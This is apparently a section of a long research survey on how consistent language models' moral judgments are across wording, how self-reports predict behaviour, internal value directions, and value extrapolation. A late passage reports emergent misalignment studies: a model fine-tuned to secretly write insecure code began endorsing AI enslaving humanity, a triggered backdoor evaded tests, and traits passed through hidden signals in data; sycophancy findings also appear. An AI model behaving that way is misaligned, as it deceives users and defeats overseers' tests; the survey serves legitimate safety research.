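Researchers can also calculate a preference from the model's probabilities, without having it generate a reply. Suppose the options are labeled 1 and 2, and the model's probability of writing "1" next is 0.66 and of writing "2" is 0.22. Its preference for the first option is 0.66 / (0.66 + 0.22) = 0.75. The researcher then swaps the options and averages the two results. If the same option now gets 0.55, the average is 0.65. Researchers don't have to repeat the question in the same order, but some companies don't disclose the probabilities, and the method measures the preference before the model has written out any reasoning.

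Averaging over the two orders removes the effect of position from the estimate but hides how large that effect was. A model that always picks whichever option comes first scores 0.50, the same as a model that is indifferent between the two.

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) looked at the answers before averaging them. They showed five models pairs of short descriptions of wrongdoing and asked which was morally worse. The models were GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick, all with extended reasoning switched off. Each set covered seven kinds of wrong, such as physical harm, unfairness and disloyalty, giving 21 pairs. Each model answered 12 sets, one for each combination of six severity levels and two orders.

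Like the GARP test in the war dilemma, this test checks for cycles. In 36 of the 60 sets, the model's more probable answers fitted a single ranking. Tossing a coin for each of the 21 pairs in a set would produce a ranking only about once in 416 attempts. But most of the rankings were weak. In just 8 sets, the model gave at least 90% probability to the answer that fitted the ranking in every pair.

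The rankings also depended on which option came first. Reversing the order of the options changed the ranking, or the pattern of cycles, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one of Grok's sets, physical harm moved from the worst of the seven wrongs to the second least bad.

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all severities and orders, four of the five models had clear and nearly identical rankings, with physical harm as the worst wrong and disloyalty as the least bad. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, this average ranking did not match the ranking in any of the model's 12 separate sets. Wasson and colleagues call the average ranking an artifact of averaging.

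That conclusion may be too strong. An exact match is a demanding standard, because swapping two neighbouring wrongs breaks it. Averaging may also have cancelled the effect of position and left a real but weak tendency. In either case, the average ranking is a poor guide to a model's answer on a particular pair. The ranking also may reflect severity rather than the kind of wrong, because human raters had found the physical harms more severe than the disloyal acts in every set.

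### New wording, same dilemma

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) is the largest test of wording. It uses 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a real dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models classified each dispute as the fault of the narrator, the other party, both or neither, or as needing more information.

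Some of the rewritten posts had small surface edits, such as a different time of day or an extra irrelevant sentence. Others told the story from a new point of view, either in the third person or in the first person without the forum's usual language. The researchers also left some posts unchanged and varied the instructions. They asked for an explanation before the verdict, moved the instructions into the system prompt (a message that sets up the conversation), or gave no instructions and let the model reply freely. The table shows how often the verdict changed.

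| | Surface edit | New point of view | Explanation first | Instructions moved | Free reply | Three identical runs disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7% | 17% | 21% | 39% | 47% | 4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7% | 23% | 13% | 11% | 53% | 6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8% | 27% | 27% | 19% | 51% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 8% | 30% | 30% | 21% | 69% | 10% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the effect of surface edits is largely within the models' random variation. But the last column counts every dilemma on which three identical runs did not all agree. A single new answer would differ from the model's usual one less often than that, so the edits probably had a small effect beyond random variation, at least on GPT-4.1.

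Changing the point of view had a much larger effect, though point of view may be morally relevant. People who tell their own story have an interest in the verdict, so a careful reader might discount parts of what they say, whereas a third-person account reads more like established fact. But this cannot explain all of the changes, because verdicts also changed 21% of the time when the new version stayed in the first person and mainly dropped the language of the forum.

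The models blamed the narrator alone in 38% of cases with the standard instructions, but in only 9% when they replied freely without instructions. A fifth of the free replies contained no verdict. Some of the apparent changes must come from sorting free text into categories, since two human raters agreed on the category only 66% of the time, though they agreed 89% of the time on whether a reply blamed the narrator at all. Even so, a benchmark that requires a verdict may be a poor guide to the advice people get when they describe their problem to a chatbot.

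The models' verdicts were least stable in close calls, as were those of the people choosing between kidney patients. The more a model's verdict on a post varied between identical runs, the more often rewriting the post changed the verdict (correlations of 0.23 to 0.49, depending on the model). In one post, a man questioned his anxious girlfriend's decision to drink tea with caffeine. Three of the four models originally blamed nobody. When the researchers replaced his closing question about whether he was in the wrong with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four models blamed him.

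Four models that reason at length before answering, including DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini, still changed 19% of their verdicts when the instructions changed.

Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, found far larger effects of wording in newer models. Each model played an assistant that had to decide whether to take a particular action. In the first scenario, the action was stopping a chemical leak without the required approval. In the second, it was recommending a costlier plan to a confused elderly customer. In the third, it was telling a customer how a financial company uses personal data, despite instructions to send a link to the policy. Each scenario had five levels of stakes, with five paraphrases at each level that kept the same facts and figures. The researchers ran every combination 100 times.

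At one level of stakes, Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate of taking the action differed by 99 percentage points between paraphrases. Eight of the nine models tested had at least one gap of more than 50 points. The nine were Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen 3.6 Plus, GLM 5.1, Mistral Large and Llama 3.3. They include the newest models in any of the tests discussed here, and models released in late 2026 may behave differently.

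These gaps are much larger than the 7% or 8% for surface edits to the Reddit posts, but the figures aren't directly comparable. The surface edits changed one detail or sentence in a long post, while the paraphrases rewrote the whole scenario. The Reddit figures are also averages over thousands of disputes, many clear-cut, while 99 points is the largest gap in a set of dilemmas that the researchers designed to have two defensible answers. Together, the results suggest that small changes in wording usually don't change a model's verdict when the case is clear, but that the verdict may depend almost entirely on wording when it isn't.

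Libert and colleagues also scored how coherently each model behaved in each scenario, from 0 to 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 on the chemical leak but 0.21 on the data policy. Across the nine models, the correlations between scores for the three pairs of scenarios are −0.58, −0.34 and 0.38. With so few models, none of these correlations can be distinguished from zero, so there is no sign that coherence in one scenario predicts coherence in another.

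### Picnics and foul smells

Researchers can also keep the dilemma unchanged and add irrelevant material before it. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) did this in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, taking the idea from situationist experiments on people. They chose 30 short stories and 30 pictures, a third of them pleasant, a third neutral and a third unpleasant. A prompt might describe a lovely picnic or a foul smell, then present a moral choice set later the same day.

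Three of the four models, Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, were small, with three or four billion parameters. The fourth was GPT-4.1. The researchers presented the options in both orders and averaged each answer's probability across the two.

Unpleasant stories had the largest effect on Llama-3.2-3B. In easy cases, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, they lowered its probability of choosing the moral action by more than 30 percentage points on average. But pleasant and neutral stories lowered it too. When the researchers compared unpleasant stories with neutral ones, no model's average drop was much more than 10 points, so most of Llama's decline seems to come from having any story before the dilemma. The added text may make it harder for a small model to process the question.

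The story's mood also mattered. After an unpleasant story, Qwen3-4B became over 20 points more likely to call everyday acts wrong, and it was over 15 points more likely to do so than after a neutral story. GPT-4.1's answers changed much less. Unpleasant stories reliably made it less likely to choose the moral action in easy cases but had no reliable effect on its choices in hard cases or its judgments of other people's behaviour.

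Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, used the same stories and reached a more optimistic conclusion. They gave eight models 1,000 moral scenarios, with and without distractions, and asked for a list of the morally relevant features. The distractions changed how many features the models listed, but the lists remained similar in meaning. This is consistent with the earlier result, because they did not ask for verdicts, and someone can recognise the same considerations twice but weigh them differently. The test also measured only whether the lists stayed the same, so a model that overlooked the same important feature both times would still do well.

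An earlier study, *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025), compared the moral reasoning of six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with that of people without training in philosophy. Human assessors rated the models at least as highly as the people on scenarios from published collections, which largely left out irrelevant details. When the researchers wrote new scenarios that hid the relevant features among irrelevant ones, several models did significantly worse than people at identifying the relevant ones.

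### Details that may matter

Changing a verdict is easier to defend when the new detail is relevant to the decision. Sauter and Schirmer started with 302 dilemmas in which one option breaks a moral rule. For example, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. The researchers then added detail that spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, described the suffering it would relieve (such as terrified screams), or made the strangers in danger "your family".

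The researchers tested 22 models from six developers, ranging from 4 billion to more than 600 billion parameters and including Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o mini. With the original wording, 19 of the 22 usually followed the rule. Adding any of the details made nearly every model more likely to break it, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. Turning on extended reasoning made little difference in the models where the researchers tried it.

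To see whether the extra detail changed rule-abiding models less, Sauter and Schirmer plotted each model's average willingness to break rules with the detail against its average without it. All three slopes were close to 1, which means that the detail moved strict and lenient models by about the same amount on average. A slope of 0 would have meant that it erased the original differences between models.

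The imaginary Ana and Ben followed this pattern when they both became less willing to sacrifice but kept their order. If one model shifts by 5 points and another by 15, the second can overtake the first only if they started less than 10 points apart. Models whose shifts fall in the usual range therefore largely keep their order. But each model's position is an average over more than a hundred dilemmas, so we can't infer from this consistency whether two models would keep their order in a particular dilemma.

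The researchers also surveyed 132 people about 20 of the dilemmas. People's willingness to break the rule rose by 12.2 points when breaking it would help someone close to them, 10.5 points when they read about the suffering, and 8.3 points when they read about the benefits. Most of the models, though not Claude Sonnet 4.5, reacted most strongly to the benefits. This may be because a language model has no family, so the words "your family" can at most lead it to answer as a person in that position would.

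Vivid suffering had the opposite effect on Bartels's students, probably because he described the victim of the sacrifice, while Sauter and Schirmer described the people who would be helped by breaking the rule. Vividness alone would therefore be a poor abstract feature for predicting answers to a new dilemma.

A model that agrees with people about the original dilemmas may still react differently to the added details. GPT-4o mini agreed with the survey on 65% of the original dilemmas and a small model called OpenHermes on 35%, yet the size of OpenHermes's shifts matched people's better for two of the three kinds of detail. However, the survey is too small to establish which models react most like people. A correlation across 20 dilemmas has to reach about 0.45 to be statistically significant, and only three of the 18 correlations published for the best-matching model from each developer do.

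The effect of a relationship on models' answers also depends on which question they are asked. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) describes a test in which someone witnesses a crime committed by a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. Six models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, answered three questions about each case: whether it is right to report the crime, whether people do report it, and "Do you report it in that situation?"

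The models nearly always judged reporting to be right, whoever the culprit was, but they predicted that people would report relatives and friends much less often than strangers. When asked about their own decision, they gave answers that resembled their moral judgments more than their predictions. For Tassy and colleagues' students, by contrast, closeness mattered more to stated choices than to moral judgments. Anyone who used these models' stated decisions to predict human ones would probably underestimate loyalty.

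### Different arguments within one moral theory

A model's answers might disagree partly because different prompts lead it to apply different moral theories. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, tried to rule this out by keeping the theory fixed. They wrote four scenarios and, for each, three prompts in the language of duties, three in the language of consequences and three in the language of character. They gave the prompts to three fairly small models, Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. They then used Gemini and human annotators to translate the answers into logical formulas, and compared the three answers in each group pair by pair.

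The highest reported contradiction rate, 78% of pairs, comes from a single scenario, in which someone tells a dying mother with dementia that her late husband is at the shop. In that scenario, the prompts about duties produced conflicts in two of three pairs for Mistral, two of three for GPT-OSS and all three for Llama, or seven of nine overall. Across all scenarios and theories, the published results add up to 19 conflicts in 108 pairs, or about 18%.

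Even the lower figure may overstate the inconsistency, because a consistent person could answer the prompts differently. One prompt describes the lie as a violation of the duty to tell the truth, while another describes telling the truth as a failure of the duty to protect a vulnerable person. Both contain the question "Is this morally correct?", but it refers to opposite acts, and the prompts give opposite arguments.

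Some of the conflicts also look more like differences in emphasis. In one of Llama's answers, whether the lie is right depends on motives and consequences, and in another, on weighing honesty against the need to protect the mother. Nokhiz and colleagues count these as conflicting because the formulas don't match, but in both answers the lie is a possible act of compassion that has to be judged in context. The experiment is better evidence that these models adapt their reasoning to the argument in the prompt than that they contradict themselves.

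### When is sameness a failure?

A model's moral reasoning may be flawed if it never changes, as well as if it changes with every prompt. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, ranging from Ministral 8B to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B. They gave each model six classic dilemmas, including ones about stolen food, a broken promise and the trolley problem. Other language models then sorted the 13 models' explanations into the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral reasoning, which run from avoiding punishment (stage 1) to universal principles (stage 6).

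About half of human adults reason mainly at stage 4, which is about following society's rules. By comparison, 86% of the models' explanations were at stage 5 or 6. The average stage varied little between dilemmas, from 5.28 for the stolen food to 5.61 for the trolley. Kasat and colleagues take this as a sign that the models have learned a lofty way of talking about morality and use it whatever the problem.

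But the stages describe the style of an explanation, not the verdict. A philosopher might also appeal to principles in all six cases while accepting some of the acts and condemning others. To show that a model ignores the differences between dilemmas, researchers would have to change a feature that ought to alter the verdict and find that the verdict stays the same.

In a 2026 *Nature* paper, Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities propose routinely making both kinds of change. They distinguish moral performance, which is giving acceptable answers, from moral competence, which is giving them because of the morally relevant considerations. One obstacle, which they call the facsimile problem, is that it is hard to tell whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data, as *Anthropomorphism in the age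 of Large Language Models* (2026) explains. A model trained on decades of writing about the trolley problem may answer it well but fail on a case nobody has discussed.

Haas and colleagues therefore recommend unfamiliar cases. They also recommend putting each case in several wordings and formats, and changing both relevant and irrelevant details, according to the university news service UAB Reporter (2026). For example, lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but may be fine when planning a surprise party, so a competent model's verdict should change with that detail but not with whether the lie is told on a Monday or a Tuesday. Haas and colleagues add that morality varies between cultures, so for some questions no single pattern of answers will be right everywhere, and evaluators may need separate tests for different cultures.

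The experiment by Libert and colleagues comes closest to this design, because it varies the stakes as well as the wording. When results were averaged over the paraphrases, most models responded to the stakes in an orderly way. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the more expensive plan to an elderly customer in 96% of runs when the extra cost was trivial, but in 2% when it would take half of her monthly pension.

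On the data policy, Claude Sonnet 4.6 disclosed the information almost every time, at every level of stakes, while Kimi K2.6 mostly sent the link. Both preferences were stable, and the researchers scored the models almost equally without judging which preference was right. They then added facts that settled which choice was correct. In some versions, the legal team had warned that the internal documents contained errors, and the customer preferred to read the policy online. Claude often disclosed the information anyway. It would have scored perfectly on a test that changed only the wording, but it chose correctly in about 72% of the cases that the new facts settled. Disclosing every time would have been correct in half of those cases.

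## Do a language model's values carry over to what it does elsewhere?

The easiest way to predict how a language model will behave is to ask it about itself. Researchers have given models the same personality questionnaires that psychologists use with people. The answers are useful only if they match what the model does on other tasks.

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) compared how 12 models rated themselves with how they behaved. The models first rated themselves on self-control and on the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits that includes agreeableness and neuroticism. They then completed tasks adapted from psychology experiments, such as a card game that measures risk-taking and a test of stereotyped word associations. To measure sycophancy, the researchers had each model answer moral dilemmas, then showed it the same dilemmas with a user's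 opposing opinion to see whether it would change its answer.

Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the same direction as in people, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Only the largest Qwen model reliably did better than chance, with 82% of its links in the same direction as in people. Telling a model to be agreeable greatly raised its agreeableness score but had almost no effect on its sycophancy.

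This was a hard test, since broad traits predict single acts poorly in people too. The questionnaires and the tasks were also in separate conversations, so a model had no record of how it had described itself.

### Asking about a specific act

Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, removed both obstacles by using the theory of planned behaviour, which predicts an act from a person's attitudes and intentions towards that act. They asked the model whether it intended to flip cards carefully in a particular game, rather than whether it was cautious in general, as a Big Five questionnaire might. In people, such intentions correlate with behaviour at about 0.47.

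Each of 11 models did four tasks under 54 combinations of settings, which varied the system prompt, the randomness of the model's word choices and the questionnaire. For example, one version of the sycophancy questionnaire was about judging independently, and the other was about deferring to others when uncertain. When the questionnaire was still in the conversation, self-reports correlated with behaviour at 0.40 on average across honesty, sycophancy and risk-taking. The best Big Five correlations on these tasks were about 0.07.

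The researchers then put the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations. The last column of the table shows how closely a model's behaviour with the questionnaire in view matched its behaviour without it.

| | Self-report and behaviour, same conversation | Self-report and behaviour, separate conversations | Behaviour with and without the questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
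| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Stereotyped associations | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

These are correlations within each model, averaged over the models. They show whether a model's behavior changes along with its self-description from one setting to another. Someone choosing between two models needs to know whether the one that describes itself as less sycophantic actually is, and these correlations don't show that.

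Suppose one model rates its intention to defer at 2 out of 5 and switches 10% of its answers under pressure, while another rates it at 4 and switches 40%. The ratings correctly show which model defers more. But if a new system prompt raises the first model's rating to 3 and its behaviour stays the same, the new rating wrongly suggests that the model has become more deferential. Kocielnik and colleagues report that differences between models in self-reports correlate with differences in behaviour, and they recommend using questionnaires to choose a model. However, a correlation based on 11 models is imprecise.

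The results for sycophancy and honesty differed more because of the models' behaviour than because of their self-reports, which were fairly steady across conversations for both sycophancy (0.59) and honesty (0.81). Reading a questionnaire about deference changed how much the models deferred. In Qwen3-235B, the settings that produced the most switching when the model could see the questionnaire tended to produce the least when it could not (a correlation of −0.96). The apparent link between self-report and sycophancy was therefore largely a carry-over effect from the questionnaire.

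The honesty task was less open to this influence. It measured whether a model's confidence in its factual answers matched their accuracy, and how that confidence changed on review. These seem to depend more on the model than on what it has just read, though Kocielnik and colleagues call this explanation provisional. The task has little to do with lying, so the result does not show that a model that calls itself honest will refuse to deceive a customer.

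The averages hide large differences between models. With all the tasks combined, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation in separate conversations. Giving the models characters to play made their self-reports steadier but did not make their behaviour match those reports. For honesty, the correlation fell from 0.53 to 0.38.

Stereotyped associations were the most stable behaviour, but the more strongly a model stated its intention to avoid bias, the more stereotyped its associations were. A researcher can still use such a correlation to make predictions, but only after measuring the behaviour and learning that it is the opposite of what the self-reports suggest.

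### From blame to the allocation of a kidney

Sometimes a model's judgment poorly predicts its decision even though the two are consistent. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) gave 12 models stories in which two patients need the same kidney and one has a history of heavy drinking, smoking or another harmful habit. Seven of the models answered with and without extended reasoning.

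Models and people gave almost identical ratings of how responsible this patient was for the habit, averaging 4.43 and 4.42 out of 5. When they had to allocate the kidney, 68% of people chose the patient without the habit. Models did so in 9% of choices with extended reasoning and 25% without it, and mostly opted to decide at random.

The models also rated allocation by past behaviour as more unfair than people did (5.6 versus 3.9 out of 7). When a model rated the patient as highly responsible but still chose a random draw, it usually acknowledged the responsibility in its written reasoning but set it aside for the sake of equal treatment. The result was similar when the researchers asked only the allocation question, so it was not caused by having just rated the patient.

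Most models weight responsibility heavily when they judge blame but hardly at all when they allocate kidneys. Anyone who assumed that the models connect the two as most people do would mispredict most of the decisions. The models also gave more weight than people did to what the patient could have known. Without extended reasoning, they favoured the other patient in 37% of choices when the patient with the habit had known the risks, but in 13% when that patient had no access to the information. People's answers hardly changed between the two cases.

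The preference for a random draw carried over to other medical settings. With smoking as the habit, models favoured the non-smoker in 16% of choices about kidneys, 12% about lung cancer treatment and 23% about hip replacements. Claude Haiku without extended reasoning was an exception, always choosing at random for kidneys and lung cancer treatment but giving the hip replacement to the non-smoker 85% of the time. In the hip story, smoking had not caused the disease but made recovery harder. A model might reasonably favour the non-smoker as the patient likely to benefit more, so Haiku's result is weak evidence of inconsistency.

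### A character's good and bad deeds

After doing a good deed, people may do another or feel entitled to be a little selfish. After a bad deed, they may try to make amends. In *Echoes of Deeds*, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026) looked for similar effects in eight small language models, with one to nine billion parameters.

Each model played a character who faced a choice, such as whether to return all, half or none of an accidental €30 credit. Before the choice, the model was given a good, neutral or bad deed from the character's past that was irrelevant to the choice. The researchers combined 120 sets of deeds with 120 choices and rotated the option labels.

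Good deeds generally made models more likely to choose the moral option, and bad deeds had less effect. The gap was largest in Gemma 2 9B, which was 15.4 percentage points more likely to choose the moral option after a good deed than after a bad one, though the true gap could plausibly be from 7 to 25 points. The gap was 0.1 points in OLMo 2 1B, the smallest model. Adding a second and third good deed generally strengthened the effect.

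A person who has behaved well may be more likely to do so again, which gives a model some reason to use the record. This cannot fully explain the record's influence, because a deed by a different named person still shifted the choice in three models, although its influence shrank in four. Any mention of good conduct may also make a good ending seem a more natural continuation of the text.

The past deeds in this experiment are those of a character in a story, so the results do not show whether a model that has just refused to help with one fraud is more likely to refuse the next. Testing that would require a record of the model's own choices.

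### Directions inside a model

Researchers can also look for values in the calculations that produce an answer. A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents every word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, called an activation. One can think of these numbers as the coordinates of a point, and of a direction in activation space as a way for the point to move, like north on a map.

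Researchers can find a direction by subtracting one average activation from another. Suppose activations had only two numbers, and averaged (3, 1) for prompts with a good deed and (1, 1) for prompts with a neutral one. The difference is (2, 0), so only the first number changes along the direction. Researchers can then score a new prompt by how far its activation lies along the direction. They can also steer the model by adding a multiple of the direction to its activations, or subtracting one, while it answers.

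La Cava and Tagarelli found such a direction for the character's past conduct in every model. Adding it to prompts with neutral histories raised the probability of the moral choice by up to 17 points, and subtracting it lowered the probability by up to 16. In 14 of 16 comparisons, the effect was larger than that of a direction built from pleasant events with no moral content, so the direction captures more than how pleasant the events were.

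To check whether the direction depended on the domain of the choice, the researchers left out each moral domain in turn, estimated the direction from the others, and used it to steer the model's choices in the omitted domain. In seven of the eight models, adding the direction and subtracting it both moved choices the intended way. The test was not completely independent, because the researchers kept the point of intervention they had already selected on validation data. On an outside collection of moral stories, steering worked both ways in five of the eight models.

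Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) found similar results for personality in *From Representations to Behaviors*. They started from the psychologist David Funder's view that persons, situations and behaviours have to be understood together. They treated internal features of a model as the "person", and found these features by comparing opposite reactions to the same situation, such as a warm and a cold reply to a friend. They then steered an eight-billion-parameter model along these features while it gave advice in new situations.

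| Share of advice at the high end of the trait | Steered down | No steering | Steered up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 63% | 71% | 78% |
| Conscientiousness | 83% | 87% | 90% |
| Extraversion | 40% | 45% | 66% |
| Neuroticism | 10% | 21% | 44% |
| Openness | 52% | 52% | 54% |

The same features also changed the model's scores on a test of social abilities. Steering agreeableness up rather than down improved the model's answers about managing anger and acting ethically, but worsened its answers on several tasks that call for self-direction. In both tests, the model only answered questions about written scenarios.

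These results are compatible with the weak link between self-reports and behaviour. Steering shows that one internal change can move a model's answers in many situations at once, but not that ordinary differences in its behaviour come from changes along the same internal direction. If a model's agreeableness stays almost constant in normal use and its answers vary for other reasons, a questionnaire will predict little about its behaviour, even if steering has a strong effect.

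### The direction transfers but the threshold does not

A direction can help predict moral judgments only if it keeps its meaning when the text changes. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tests this in small OLMo models using moral foundations theory, which divides moral concerns into care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

For each foundation, a simple classifier was trained on 32 pairs of sentences. One sentence in each pair involved the foundation, and the other was a neutral sentence of similar length and topic. The classifier learned a direction that separated the two and a threshold score above which a sentence counts as moral. It was then tested on short stories in which two foundations conflict, such as one about a nurse who breaks protocol to relieve a dying patient's pain.

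The directions transferred well. On average, the moral story scored higher than its neutral partner in over 90% of pairs. But the thresholds often failed to transfer, and the classifiers for loyalty and authority did little better than chance at labelling individual stories.

An invented example shows how both results can be true. Suppose moral sentences score 3 and neutral ones 1, so a threshold of 2 separates them. In stories, moral texts score 1.5 and neutral ones 0.5. The moral text still scores higher in every pair, but the old threshold labels everything neutral. The change resembles a mean-level shift among people. A researcher could keep the direction and use a few labelled stories to set a new threshold.

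This direction detects whether a text raises a concern such as care or loyalty, but it doesn't indicate what the nurse should do. Knowing how a model represents two concerns separately also reveals little about how it represents a conflict between them. Averaged over layers, the directions for the two foundations in a dilemma accounted for only about 9% of the dilemma's direction, compared with 4% for pairs of foundations it did not involve. Some of the rest probably reflects the style of the stories. Reblitz-Richardson leaves open whether the models use these directions when they write.

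### One mechanism for theft and bad manners

Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, looked for the parts of a model that change its verdicts. They studied attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier words, in 14 models with one to 14 billion parameters. The models completed sentences such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally", which could naturally end with either "justified" or "wrong".

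The researchers wrote pairs of phrases that differ in a word or two, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. They ran a model on the worse phrase but replaced one attention head's output with its output from a run on the better phrase. If the model's verdict improved, that head carried part of the difference between the phrases. They selected the ten heads in each model that they had identified as most distinctively moral using an earlier set of moral sentences.

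They then tried the same ten heads on 227 new pairs, including 80 moral pairs and 107 about prudence, etiquette, aesthetics or evidence, such as whether someone checks a surprising statistic before citing it. Five people who did not know the intended categories had confirmed that those 107 pairs hardly involved morality.

The supposedly moral heads carried about the same share of the effect for moral pairs as for the others. The ratio of the first share to the second was 1.00 when the sentence contained the word "morally" and 0.90 when it did not. Without that word, the heads were just as active for phrases in which something good or bad happens to a person. They seem to contribute to judgments of good and bad in general.

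To check whether the models need these heads, Liga and colleagues also switched off all ten while the models judged 400 scenarios from an existing ethics test. This reduced the difference between the models' responses to acceptable and unacceptable conduct by 37% to 39%, compared with 1% to 3% when they switched off ten random heads.

Models can still distinguish moral questions from questions of manners. When the researchers asked which standard a phrase involved, the models favoured the right one 81% to 92% of the time. In eight models, the researchers also removed the direction that carries this information. In seven, the preference for the better moral phrase fell by 2% to 11%, while preferences about the other standards fell less or not at all. The mechanism therefore has a specifically moral part, but it appears to be small.

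If a model uses so much of the same mechanism for moral and non-moral verdicts, training in one domain could easily affect another. The experiment shows only that such transfer is possible, since further training might change either the shared heads or something specific to the training task.

### What training adds

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. Later training teaches it to follow instructions and behave acceptably. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, before and after this later training.

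All seven models already had separate directions for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity after pretraining. Later training strengthened some of these directions and weakened others. For instance, it made care more distinct in Llama 3.1 8B but all five less distinct in Qwen2.5 7B.

When the researchers steered the models along these directions, answers to a moral questionnaire shifted as intended in 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation. Answers to a general values questionnaire and a question about political ideology also shifted in ways that fit research on people, who tend to be more conservative if they care more about loyalty, authority and sanctity. The directions link related attitudes, though these tests used only questionnaires.

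Later training can also make a model describe itself more consistently without making its behaviour consistent. Han and colleagues compared six pretrained models with their instruction-trained versions. The trained versions described themselves as more open and agreeable and less neurotic, and their Big Five scores varied 40% less. Yet the instruction-trained models' self-descriptions failed to predict their behaviour.

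### When a narrow lesson spreads

The most striking evidence that the effects of training spread to other situations comes from fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a small set of examples. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding exchanges in which the assistant supplied code with security flaws and did not mention them. None of the examples involved politics, violence or the treatment of people.

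The fine-tuned model nevertheless began giving malicious advice and saying that AI should enslave humanity. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers had selected, and about 6% of the time on a broader set. The original GPT-4o almost never did so on the selected questions.

A control experiment helps identify what had spread. The researchers used the same flawed code but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. A model fine-tuned on these exchanges did not become broadly malicious, so writing flawed code was not enough to cause the change. In the harmful version, the assistant also secretly acted against the user's interests, an abstract feature that could recur in conversations on any subject.

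When the researchers trained a model to write insecure code only if the request contained a particular trigger, it gave malicious answers on many subjects, but mainly when the trigger was present. Such a model would pass any test that left out the trigger. The first model, which was trained without a trigger, became more likely to give malicious answers, but most of its answers were still acceptable.

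Traits can also spread without any visible shared feature. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, instructed a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned another copy of the original model on the numbers. When asked for its favourite animal, the second copy chose the owl about 60% of the time, up from 12%. A tendency to give malicious answers could pass between models in a similar way, and reading the training data would not have revealed either trait. The transfer generally failed when the two models came from different base models, which suggests that the signal lay in quirks of the shared network.

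Training for an attractive trait can have unwanted effects too. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) found that models trained to reply more warmly made more factual errors and agreed more readily with users' false beliefs. Checking only the tone of the replies would have missed these problems.

All three experiments studied side effects of training on something else. Researchers would need a different experiment to test whether a value that developers want, such as candour with patients, spreads from medical conversations to financial advice. They would have to train a model to be candid in medical conversations alone, then measure its candour about money. They would also need to give a second copy the same amount of training on neutral medical material, because the extra training alone might change the model's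 financial advice.

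## How far can a person's values be extrapolated from past choices?

Value extrapolation means inferring what a person's values imply for cases they have not judged, such as whether someone who favours candour about medicine would also favour it about money. Researchers can partly test this by hiding some of a person's choices, predicting them from the rest and counting the correct predictions. The count means little unless it is compared with how many predictions would be correct if they always chose the most popular answer, and with how often people give the same answer when asked again.

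### Twenty choices to predict twenty more

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) used the choices of 132 people who had each decided 40 times which of two patients should get a kidney. The patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependents. The researchers gave eight language models 20 of a person's choices and asked them to predict the other 20 as if they were that person. For comparison, they fitted two simple programs to the same 20 choices: a decision tree, which is a short series of yes-or-no rules, and a small neural network.

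| | Correct without the person's choices | Correct with 20 of the person's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the eight language models | 58.6% | 58.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best with examples | 58.5% | 64.2% |
| Decision tree for each person | – | 76.6% |
| Small neural network for each person | – | 82.4% |

Random guessing would score 50%. The 20 choices clearly held useful information about the person, but the eight language models, which included GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, hardly used it. Newer models may learn more from examples.

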